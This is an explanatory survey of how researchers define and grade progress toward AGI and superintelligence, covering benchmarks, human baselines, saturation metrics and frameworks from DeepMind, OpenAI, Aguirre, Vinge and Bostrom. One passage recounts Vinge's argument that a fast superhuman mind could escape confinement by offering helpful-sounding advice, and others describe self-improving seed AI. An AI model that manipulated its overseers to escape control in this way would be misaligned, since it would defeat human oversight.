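# Milestones on the path to AGI and superintelligence, and what past AI benchmarks show about progress along it

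## What stages and milestones are meant to measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds them. Researchers, companies and forecasters describe progress towards both as a series of stages and mark it with milestones, which are achievements or thresholds they treat as signs of how far AI has come. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo later beat the best players of the board game Go, and the company's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins. Commentators have counted all of these achievements, and many scores on written tests, as steps towards AGI.

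People disagree about what Deep Blue's win indicated, and the answer depends partly on what the stages are.

### The usual sequence

Most accounts begin with narrow superintelligence, which is performance above every human in one task or field, with little or no ability outside it. A pocket calculator is narrowly superintelligent at arithmetic. In a 2014 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put bats in the same class because they interpret sonar better than people do. Bostrom thought the deeper issues would arise only with machines general enough to substitute for humans in all areas.

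An AGI would be a single system that could do many different tasks, such as preparing a small firm's tax return and learning unfamiliar office software, about as well as an ordinary adult. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models already are. In their view, today's systems fall short in generality.

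Weak superintelligence is AI somewhat above human level. Bostrom used the term in 1998 for a human-like mind that runs faster, though other authors use "weak" differently. If such a mind thought a hundred times faster than a person, it would do a year of thinking in under four days, but a patient human could have come up with any of its ideas.

Strong superintelligence is far above human level, either because it thinks in a better way or because it outperforms large groups of people. Genewein and colleagues describe a concrete version, artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI could do this in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, and in virtually every domain of human activity. They exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold because each is superhuman in only one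 domain.

The boundaries between stages are blurry. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, and they place a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks somewhere between AGI and ASI without naming that stage. A more serious complication is that the stages differ in both level of intelligence and generality. George Musser (2026) notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the two are independent: calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework grades systems on each separately. The step from narrow superintelligence to AGI is a gain in breadth, so a chess program does not approach AGI by getting better at chess. The steps after AGI are mostly gains in level.

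### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious. Gubrud also doubted that there would be a distinct moment when machines equaled humans. A machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people at once, because it would never tire and would have direct access to fast calculation and databases.

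The term in general use has a different origin, which Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, gives 2001 and 2007. Goertzel disliked the existing term "strong AI" because it implied that current systems were "weak", which seemed unfair to a chess player as good as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also used the phrase for a thesis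 about whether programs can have minds.

The term "AGI" caught on partly as a complaint. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s felt projects like Deep Blue had narrowed the field to single tasks, and that they used the term to try to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as a pejorative for everybody else's work. So from early on, many people who used the term did not regard a win at chess as progress towards their goal. Usage has since drifted. Musser reports that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

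### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

Most milestones now come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. To compare a system with people, they need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group on the same tasks. For a good baseline, Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, drawn in proportions that match the population. These adults would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system.

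*HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text, and found a human baseline in only 49. Only one of the 101 stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Without a human baseline, even a high score doesn't show that AI has reached human level on a benchmark.

Benchmarks also wear out. At saturation, the top systems score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a number. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which is the difference that chance alone might produce on a test of that size. Calling the result R, they compute an index of exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the leaders bunch together. (To keep very large tests from dominating,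 they count a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, the square root.)

Suppose the best model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 94%. The standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, R is about 0.3, and the index is 0.91, which is very high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 85% instead, the index would fall below 0.01. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

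That formula does not include human performance. If models pass the human baseline but still differ measurably from one another, the benchmark remains useful. Models can also bunch together at a low score because all of them are stuck, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Their index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish stagnation from a test that models have solved. Telling the two apart requires looking at the score itself and at whether the test was any good.

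### Which humans?

Whether an AI system beats humans depends on which humans it is compared with. On a hypothetical test of 100 hard yes-or-no questions, guessing would earn about 50 points. Suppose the median adult scores 55, a typical expert 70, and the best individual in the world 95. An AI system that scores 85 then beats the median adult and the typical expert, but not the best individual.

It also scores below a fairly small committee. If eleven of those experts vote on every question and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. Real experts share blind spots, so a real committee would gain less from voting, but it would still gain some. The same score of 85 can therefore be reported as "above human level", "above expert level" or "still below human level", depending on which humans it is compared with.

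GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites an average score of about 70% for experts in the relevant field and scores of 85–88% for leading models. The models therefore score above the average expert, but these figures don't show how they compare with the best specialist on each question or with several specialists working together.

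Romero and colleagues would replace the single human average with a scale based on the whole world population. If a share p of all people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is −log(p), where the base of the logarithm is estimated from test data. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand, or about eight million people, at level 3. The scale's weak point is its data, because no one has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues instead have a language model extrapolate from existing test-takers, adjusting for factors such as age and schooling.

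Percentiles need similar care. A system at the 99th percentile of Burnell and colleagues' proposed sample would match almost anyone in it, but in a country with 50 million adults like those sampled, half a million would still do better.

Definitions of AGI also differ in which people they compare AI with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one that requires AI to do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human", and another that compares AI with domain experts. According to The Decoder, Legg uses "minimal AGI" for the cognitive tasks that most people can do and "full AGI" for the entire range of human cognition, up to devising new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because one compares AI with the median adult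 and the other with Einstein.

The human baseline also changes. People perform better with better textbooks and software, and people with access to an ASI could in principle match an ASI on anything. Genewein and colleagues limit the people in the comparison to 2010 technology, partly to rule out that last case.

### Proxies, and three claims a milestone might support

Nobody can measure generality directly. Legg suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, for practical purposes, a machine is an AGI once people can no longer, with some effort, find a cognitive task on which it performs below human level. A fixed test can only cover a sample of cognitive tasks, so researchers rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes chess as a proxy for "thinking" that suddenly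 mattered less after Deep Blue's win.

A test that is a good proxy for ability in people can fail as one for machines. Someone who passes the bar exam has usually learned skills the exam never asks about, such as how to read a contract or follow an argument, because people can hardly pass without them. A machine may reach the same score another way, for instance by reproducing material from its training data. Mitchell warns that a machine with a given score will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score could do. Moving the goalposts after each success may sometimes be bad faith, but it can also be a reasonable response to learning that a task did not require what everyone had assumed.

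A milestone might show that one task is solved, without implying anything further. Even that has a condition, since Akhtar and colleagues accept that a saturated benchmark means a solved task only if the benchmark was valid, meaning it measured what it was supposed to.

It might also show that ability has become broader. If so, the system, or others built by the same methods, should do better on tasks that its makers did not have in mind. A calculator's perfect record in arithmetic, by contrast, gives no reason to expect it to do well at anything else.

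Or it might show that a later stage is near. That claim needs some reason to think that little further progress is required.

The breadth of a system's abilities is different from how close it brings us to AGI or superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because the range of things one could ask a language model to do became open-ended. Someone could accept that and still think superintelligence is a long way off, since the early models did most of those things badly. Bryson points out that many narrow goals, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped machine intelligence advance. A program that wins at a game could therefore bring AGI closer even if it can't do anything else. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, describes a more extreme possibility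 called seed AI, a system good enough at AI programming to start improving itself, possibly all the way to superintelligence. Such a system might not be an AGI at the outset.

A match record or a careful look at the test questions is usually enough to show whether a task has been solved. The following sections mostly take it as given that the tasks were solved and focus on the other two claims, that ability has become broader and that a later stage is near.

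## Frameworks that grade AI from narrow skill to AGI

Judging whether an AI system has moved up a stage requires a scale with stated thresholds. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI is one such scale, and several later schemes build on it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, drew up the levels after comparing nine existing definitions of AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the view that the chatbots of 2023 already were AGI. They presented the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

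### Six principles

From the nine definitions they distilled six principles that any definition of AGI should meet.

1. It should concern what a system can do and ignore how the system does it. An AGI needs neither consciousness nor human-like thinking, and Gubrud's comparison with the complexity of the brain drops out.
2. It should cover both performance and generality. The early chatbots could attempt almost anything, but a system that writes code without being reliably correct is not yet good enough to count.
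3. The tasks should be cognitive or metacognitive. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills make a system more general, but an AGI does not need them.
4. Potential is enough. If a system could do a job, it counts, even if the law or public opinion keeps it out of that job.
5. Tests should resemble things people value in real life, even when such tests are harder to score automatically.
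6. The definition should mark out a path with several levels, as engineers do for self-driving cars, and not a single finish line.

### The grid

The levels form a grid with two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. These were the placements in 2023:

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
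|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculators, compilers | people doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
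| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none (this would be ASI) |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so an AI's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Calculators are at Level 0, despite being superhuman at arithmetic, because Morris and colleagues do not count them as AI.

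Morris and colleagues rank Deep Blue and AlphaGo at Level 4, below AlphaFold at Level 5, even though both beat world champions. They give no reason beyond the levels' thresholds. Level 4 requires only that a system match the top 1% of skilled players, while Level 5 requires it to outperform every human. They judged that AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can. Winning a match does not prove that a program can outperform every human. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by just 3.5 points to 2.5, and AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol in 2016. Stockfish and AlphaZero, which are far stronger at chess than Deep Blue was, are at Level 5.

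This explanation fits Deep Blue better than AlphaGo, since a 2017 version of AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Morris and colleagues call their 2023 placements approximate, but under them Deep Blue was never a narrow superintelligence. AlphaFold's higher rank doesn't mean that it is more general than a chess program or that its task is harder. The performance axis compares systems only with people, so a program can reach the top more easily on a task that people do badly.

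A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at one skill does not raise its rating. In September 2023, the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they were rated Emerging overall.

To move a general model up a level, testers would have to give it a broad set of tasks and compare its results with those of people skilled at each one. Morris and colleagues did not propose such a test. They left open which tasks it should include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. They expected the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are not good at everything either.

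Somewhat in tension with this, Morris and colleagues also write that finding tasks that people can typically do but a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Taken strictly, that would let a few failures outweigh many passes.

### Later placements

Ratings of general models have changed little since 2023. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that a 2025 update of the paper still put the best systems at Emerging. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Allan Dafoe from the original paper, equated AGI with the Competent level, which in their view no current model has reached. By this standard, a system can do research mathematics and still fall short of AGI. Genewein and colleagues list among current AI's achievements a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite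 time.

Others have been quicker to call a model AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* rates the AI model Astra "competent AGI", though on Forrester's own four-stage scale.

The threshold for Competent AGI has also shifted, from the median skilled adult in the 2023 paper to the median human in Genewein and colleagues' description. The difference can be large. Most people cannot translate Korean into English at all, so a model that falls short of the 2023 standard because it translates worse than most Korean-English bilinguals would still beat well over nine-tenths of the world's population.

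### Placing one model in the grid

Two human baselines are enough to start grading a real model. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with people on a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025 and is no longer Google's newest model, but the method works for any model.

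On the contest, AIME 2025, the model scored 14.25 out of 15, while the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That puts the model 2.29 standard deviations above the average. If human scores follow a normal distribution, it is at about the 98.9th percentile, which is Expert and just short of Exceptional. On the puzzles, from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, it scored 75%, while the human average was 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. That puts it 0.47 standard deviations above the average, or at about the 68th percentile, which is Competent.

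One weakness of the mathematics result is that the comparison group is secondary-school students who qualified for the contest, not a sample of skilled adults. The test also cannot show that a model is Superhuman, because even a perfect 15 would be only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or about the 99.4th percentile.

If the task list had only these two tasks and the model had to pass both, Gemini 3 Pro would be Competent. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was at about the 98th percentile in mathematics but only the 15th on the puzzles, so it would have been Emerging at most. Averaging the two results would have hidden this weakness, because the mean was 0.49 standard deviations above the human average, or about the 69th percentile. Morris, Altman and colleagues hold that a system's weakest general capabilities determine its level, and they would report its strongest ones separately.

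Two tasks are far too few to judge generality. The next table adds eight more, with invented percentiles, to show how much the judgment depends on which tasks are included.

| Task | Percentile of skilled adults | Level on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 99.5 (invented) | Exceptional |
| Contest mathematics | 98.9 | Expert |
| Coding | 95 (invented) | Expert |
| Science questions | 92 (invented) | Expert |
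| Essay writing | 75 (invented) | Competent |
| Visual puzzles | 68 | Competent |
| Reading charts | 60 (invented) | Competent |
| Planning a month-long project | 40 (invented) | Emerging |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 30 (invented) | Emerging |
| Learning an unfamiliar job over several weeks | 20 (invented) | Emerging |

The model reaches the 50th percentile on seven of the ten tasks. That makes it a Competent AGI if "most tasks" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if the phrase means nine in ten or every task.

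Without the last three tasks, the model reaches the 50th percentile on all seven that remain, so it is Competent even under the strictest rule. It also reaches the 90th percentile on four of the seven, which makes it an Expert AGI under the most lenient rule. The same model's grade therefore ranges over three levels, depending on the choice of tasks and rule.

Morris and colleagues would not accept the shorter list, because their general column requires metacognitive tasks, but published scores come mostly from lists like it. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing benchmarks for learning and metacognition, and they propose reporting ten cognitive faculties separately. The gaps matter because current systems may be weakest in those two areas. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) likens the lack of continual learning to amnesia. It gives GPT-4 an AGI score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%.

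### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, since people can choose how much of a task to hand over. The scale again has six levels:

- At Level 0, people do everything themselves.
- At Level 1, AI is a tool for routine parts of a task, such as an app that translates a sign.
- At Level 2, it is a consultant that does something substantial when a person calls on it, such as summarizing a set of documents.
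- At Level 3, it is a collaborator on equal terms. A chess player who trains with a chess engine works at this level.
- At Level 4, the AI takes the lead as an expert, and a person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks.
- At Level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent.

In this scheme, greater capability unlocks higher levels of autonomy but does not oblige anyone to use them. For example, a superhuman chess engine can still serve as a training partner. Narrow systems generally need to perform better than general ones to unlock the same level of autonomy. An Expert narrow system is likely to make a usable consultant, but so is an AGI rated only Emerging.

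The paper's forecast for Level 5 has held up less well. In 2023 Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous agents to become likely only with Exceptional AGI or ASI. Genewein and colleagues now list AI runs that autonomously found and validated nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them, although they do not count current models as AGI. One could defend the forecast because Morris and colleagues had in mind an agent that can go without continuous oversight because it acts as people intend and knows when to consult them. Finding vulnerabilities unaided does not establish that. But on this strict reading of Level 5, AI developers have deployed agents that work without close supervision before reaching the capability level at which Morris and colleagues thought this would be appropriate.

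### OpenAI's two yardsticks

OpenAI has used two measures of progress, neither of which uses percentiles. In July 2024 it showed its staff a list of five levels compiled by its executives and other senior leaders, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels, with short definitions, as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations.

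Each of OpenAI's five levels describes a different kind of ability, so each requires different evidence. Quartz reported that to move from the first level, chatbot, to the second, reasoner, a system has to solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. A third-level system, an agent, must be able to act on a user's behalf for several days. A fourth-level system would have to contribute to an invention, and a fifth-level system would have to do the work of an entire organization. In 2024, OpenAI's executives placed the company at the first level and thought it was close to the second. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the term AGI does not appear in the five levels, so it is unclear which would count as AGI.

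Current systems do much better on OpenAI's scale than on Google DeepMind's. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI's conversion of Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which looks like the work of an agent. They also cite production improvements to chip circuits, which fit the description of an innovator. Someone could therefore consistently put today's AI at OpenAI's fourth level and at DeepMind's first general level. OpenAI's short definitions set no success rate or range of tasks, so one impressive example can satisfy them, whereas a DeepMind level requires a system to typically perform at that level on most of the tasks covered.

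A system doesn't have to reach OpenAI's levels in order. AlphaFold arguably helps with invention, since drug designers can use its predicted structures, so it would qualify as an innovator even though it can't hold a conversation and would fail the test for a chatbot. An AI at the top level, able to do the work of a whole organization, would exceed any individual person, which is more than most definitions of AGI require.

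OpenAI's older standard is in its charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing a system against this definition would require a list of jobs or tasks weighted by economic value, and a comparison of the system's unaided work with that of the people who do them now. The charter does not specify whether the system must outperform typical workers or the best ones.

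Counting physical work would also make a big difference. Suppose that physical labor accounts for 40% of the value of all work in an economy and desk work for 60%. A system without a robot body would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the desk work to exceed half of the total. If only desk work counted, just over half of the desk work would be enough. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

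"Levels of AGI" credits the definition in OpenAI's charter with ignoring how a system works and offering something measurable. It objects that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price, and that an economic definition seems to require deployment. A system might be able to do a job for years before laws and customers allowed it to. The paper matches the charter's threshold to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent, where it places most other definitions.

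OpenAI has since become vaguer about what counts as AGI. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeated that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but did not define AGI or set a threshold for it.

### Aguirre's grades of general-purpose AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, starts from the confusion over the term "AGI". In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he cites leaked documents that reportedly show OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion for OpenAI. A company could meet that condition by selling more of the same product.

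Aguirre also doubts that there is such a thing as a human level, because people differ enormously at any given kind of cognitive work and because an AI can be far above them in one ability and well below in another. He therefore starts from the claim that general-purpose AI already exists and grades how capable it is:

- Human-competitive AI performs tasks at the average human level and sometimes exceeds it. Aguirre's examples are OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.
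- Expert-competitive AI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy. He thought that OpenAI's o3, given tools and suitable supporting software, might qualify in mathematics, programming and some of the hard sciences.
- Full AGI autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. It also learns efficiently and transfers what it knows to new domains.

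Superintelligence lies beyond these grades.

The first two grades differ mainly in reliability. Aguirre compares using a human-competitive system to having "a smart but limited temp worker". An expert-competitive system would do independent work of economic value, create real knowledge and produce technical work that people could count on, with only occasional dumb mistakes. To tell whether a system had reached this grade, evaluators would need to measure its error rate over many ordinary assignments, not just its score on a hard exam. A full AGI would have to work without any help or oversight, for example when carrying out original research or running a company.

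Full AGI in this sense is a much higher bar than Google DeepMind's Competent AGI. No human meets it, and Aguirre compares it to the combined intelligence of a large collection of top experts. His lowest grade, human-competitive AI, is easier to reach than Competent AGI. He lists "AGI [weak]" as a related term for it, so models from 2024 already qualify as a kind of AGI, while Google DeepMind's researchers withheld the Competent label from much stronger models in 2026. This is partly because Aguirre compares AI with average people, while the 2023 grid compares it with skilled ones. His definition of human-competitive AI also doesn't require AI to reach that level on most tasks.

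### Is generality a matter of yes or no?

Google DeepMind's grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They care about this because of its consequences for regulation. A specialized system may be dangerous within its own field, but a general one can spread problems from one sector to another, so a regulator needs to know how general a system is. They propose five grades above a null value, G.0, for systems that cannot perform a task in any domain:

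| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | the majority of human cognitive domains | none given |
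| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks in all domains | none given |

A system moves up this scale by succeeding at tasks less like those it can already do. AlphaGo would have to master other board games to reach G.2. Waymo's car would need a skill unrelated to driving, such as drafting a contract, to reach G.3. The scale also grades systems that can handle most domains separately from those that can handle all of them. As in the worked example above, that difference can matter a great deal.

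The objection applies more to the grid than to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a threshold, and a range can be wide or narrow, but their grid gives it only two columns. AlphaGo and AlphaZero therefore both count as narrow, although AlphaGo played only Go and AlphaZero also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero looks a grade more general by the definition of G.2.

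AlphaZero's grade depends on whether one is grading the learning method, which fits G.2, or a trained network, which fits G.1. Its developers used the same method for each game but trained a separate network, so the network that plays chess cannot play Go. This difficulty arises less often with language models because one trained model handles many kinds of task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's finer scale does not specify how well a system must perform in a domain for that domain to count. They grade both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet G.3 for generality, although Claude was a much better model. Some of the difference appears in their other grades, where Claude is one level higher on autonomy, ability to affect its environment and complexity of the goals it can pursue. To decide when a model has reached G.4, an assessor would have to choose a pass mark for each domain. A chatbot that gives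 mediocre answers about everything would qualify if the marks were low, and high marks would require the human baselines and agreed list of tasks that Google DeepMind's levels still lack.

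## Weak and strong superintelligence

Google DeepMind's grid has a single cell for superintelligence, which it defines as a general system that outperforms every human, and Aguirre's grades stop just short of that level. Other writers have divided the range above human level, but they disagree about what a "strong" superintelligence must be stronger than. A US executive order of September 2026 uses the term more broadly than any of them, applying "Super Intelligence" to all AI.

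### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any person, however clever. Later authors still quote this early threshold. "All" rules out narrow systems such as chess programs, and "far" rules out a machine that only slightly surpasses people. The comparison is with individuals, so a machine could qualify even if a university department could still outthink it.

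Good used this threshold to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument requires a much less capable machine than his definition describes. A seed AI that was very bad at diplomacy could start the same process, which is why some later authors define their stages by how much AI research AI can do by itself. The consequences Good had in mind could therefore arrive well before any machine met his definition.

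Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better, since today's leading systems are artificial neural networks.

### A faster mind or a better one

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, split superhuman intelligence into two kinds at a 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA. He made the distinction in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He gave the example of a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's planning would feel to them like about 32 seconds. Over several years, Vinge thought, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that would lead to escape.

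He called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He did not expect it to last, because a human-like mind would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed would be more than 57,000 years of thought.

"Strong superhumanity" would take more than running a mind faster. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. At a million times normal speed, those years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would presumably gain no such insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he guessed that such minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows and could copy and merge parts of themselves.

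Bostrom took up the distinction five years later, after a member of an email list asked whether a superintelligence could achieve anything that billions of humans could not, given enough time and resources. In his emailed reply, *Re*, Bostrom (1998) described weak superintelligence as a human-like brain running at an accelerated speed, perhaps that of a person uploaded to a computer. A strong superintelligence would also be qualitatively superior. He too used the example of a dog, saying that no speed-up would make its brain equivalent to a human one, and that some people think human brains fall short of a strong superintelligence in the same way.

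He then questioned his own distinction. If a strong superintelligence is computable, as he was sure it would be, people could in principle work through its calculations step by step and so do everything it does. But if one second of the machine's thinking took 10<sup>15</sup> basic operations, a person doing one operation per second with pencil and paper would take about 32 million years to reproduce it, and would not need to understand any of it. Bostrom concluded that "qualitatively superior" might still be the least misleading description of such a machine.

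This point also weakens the dog analogy. A person with enough paper can follow any written procedure, while a dog cannot follow one at any speed. People may therefore have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and there may be no second gap of the same kind above us. But carrying out a procedure is much easier than discovering it, and a sped-up human working unaided might never discover a superintelligence's ideas. Whether strong superintelligence in the 1998 sense is a separate stage or just a very large amount of the weak kind depends on which consideration matters more.

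In the same exchange, the questioner suggested that a Roman philosopher would mistake a modern person's answers for a superintelligence's. Bostrom replied that the Romans lacked our knowledge and conceptual tools but had about the same raw ability, so a gifted Roman child who grew up today could do what we do. He argued that if we moved to an age of superintelligences, no amount of education would let us catch up.

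That year he also defined superintelligence in general. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A mind that is merely faster may not meet this definition, since it is unclear whether speed alone makes anything "much smarter". Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

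### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence in 2014

In a 2014 book Bostrom allowed that a group could be superintelligent after all. He distinguished three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything that a human intellect can do, but faster by multiple orders of magnitude. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Their joint performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organization.
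- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Its advantage over humans is at least as large as the human advantage over chimpanzees or elephants.

Bostrom's speed and quality forms of superintelligence roughly match what he called weak and strong superintelligence in 1998. A world population 50% larger than today's would fall far short of the collective form. He illustrates that form with MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times as many people. If one person in 10 billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

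Each form suits different problems. Speed helps most with long chains of dependent steps. A collective does best when people can divide the work and check the parts separately, as in building a space shuttle. Neither may be of much use for a problem that needs a new way of thinking and can't be split up. Bostrom doubted, for example, that an office building full of hacks could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote. He also thought any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

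In the same book, Bostrom redefined "strong superintelligence" as a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. An AI on its way there first reaches the human baseline, which is a representative adult with modern information and tools, and later the "civilization baseline", where it equals humanity as a whole. He fixed both baselines at roughly their 2014 levels so that they would not rise as people improved.

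"Strong" described a kind of mind in 1998 and an amount of ability in 2014. An AI that had ideas no human could have, but less total ability than humanity combined, would be strong only in the 1998 sense. A huge population of fast, human-like minds could be strong in the 2014 sense but weak in the 1998 sense.

### Grades within a single domain

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used "weakly" and "strongly" in another sense, to describe how far a machine outperforms people at one kind of problem. His *Superintelligent* (2016) lists five grades. A subhuman system does worse than most people. A par-human system does about as well as most people, better in some places and worse in others. A weakly superhuman system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by a single point, would be weakly superhuman at best. A strongly superhuman system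 beats all humans by a significant margin. An optimal system performs as well as possible.

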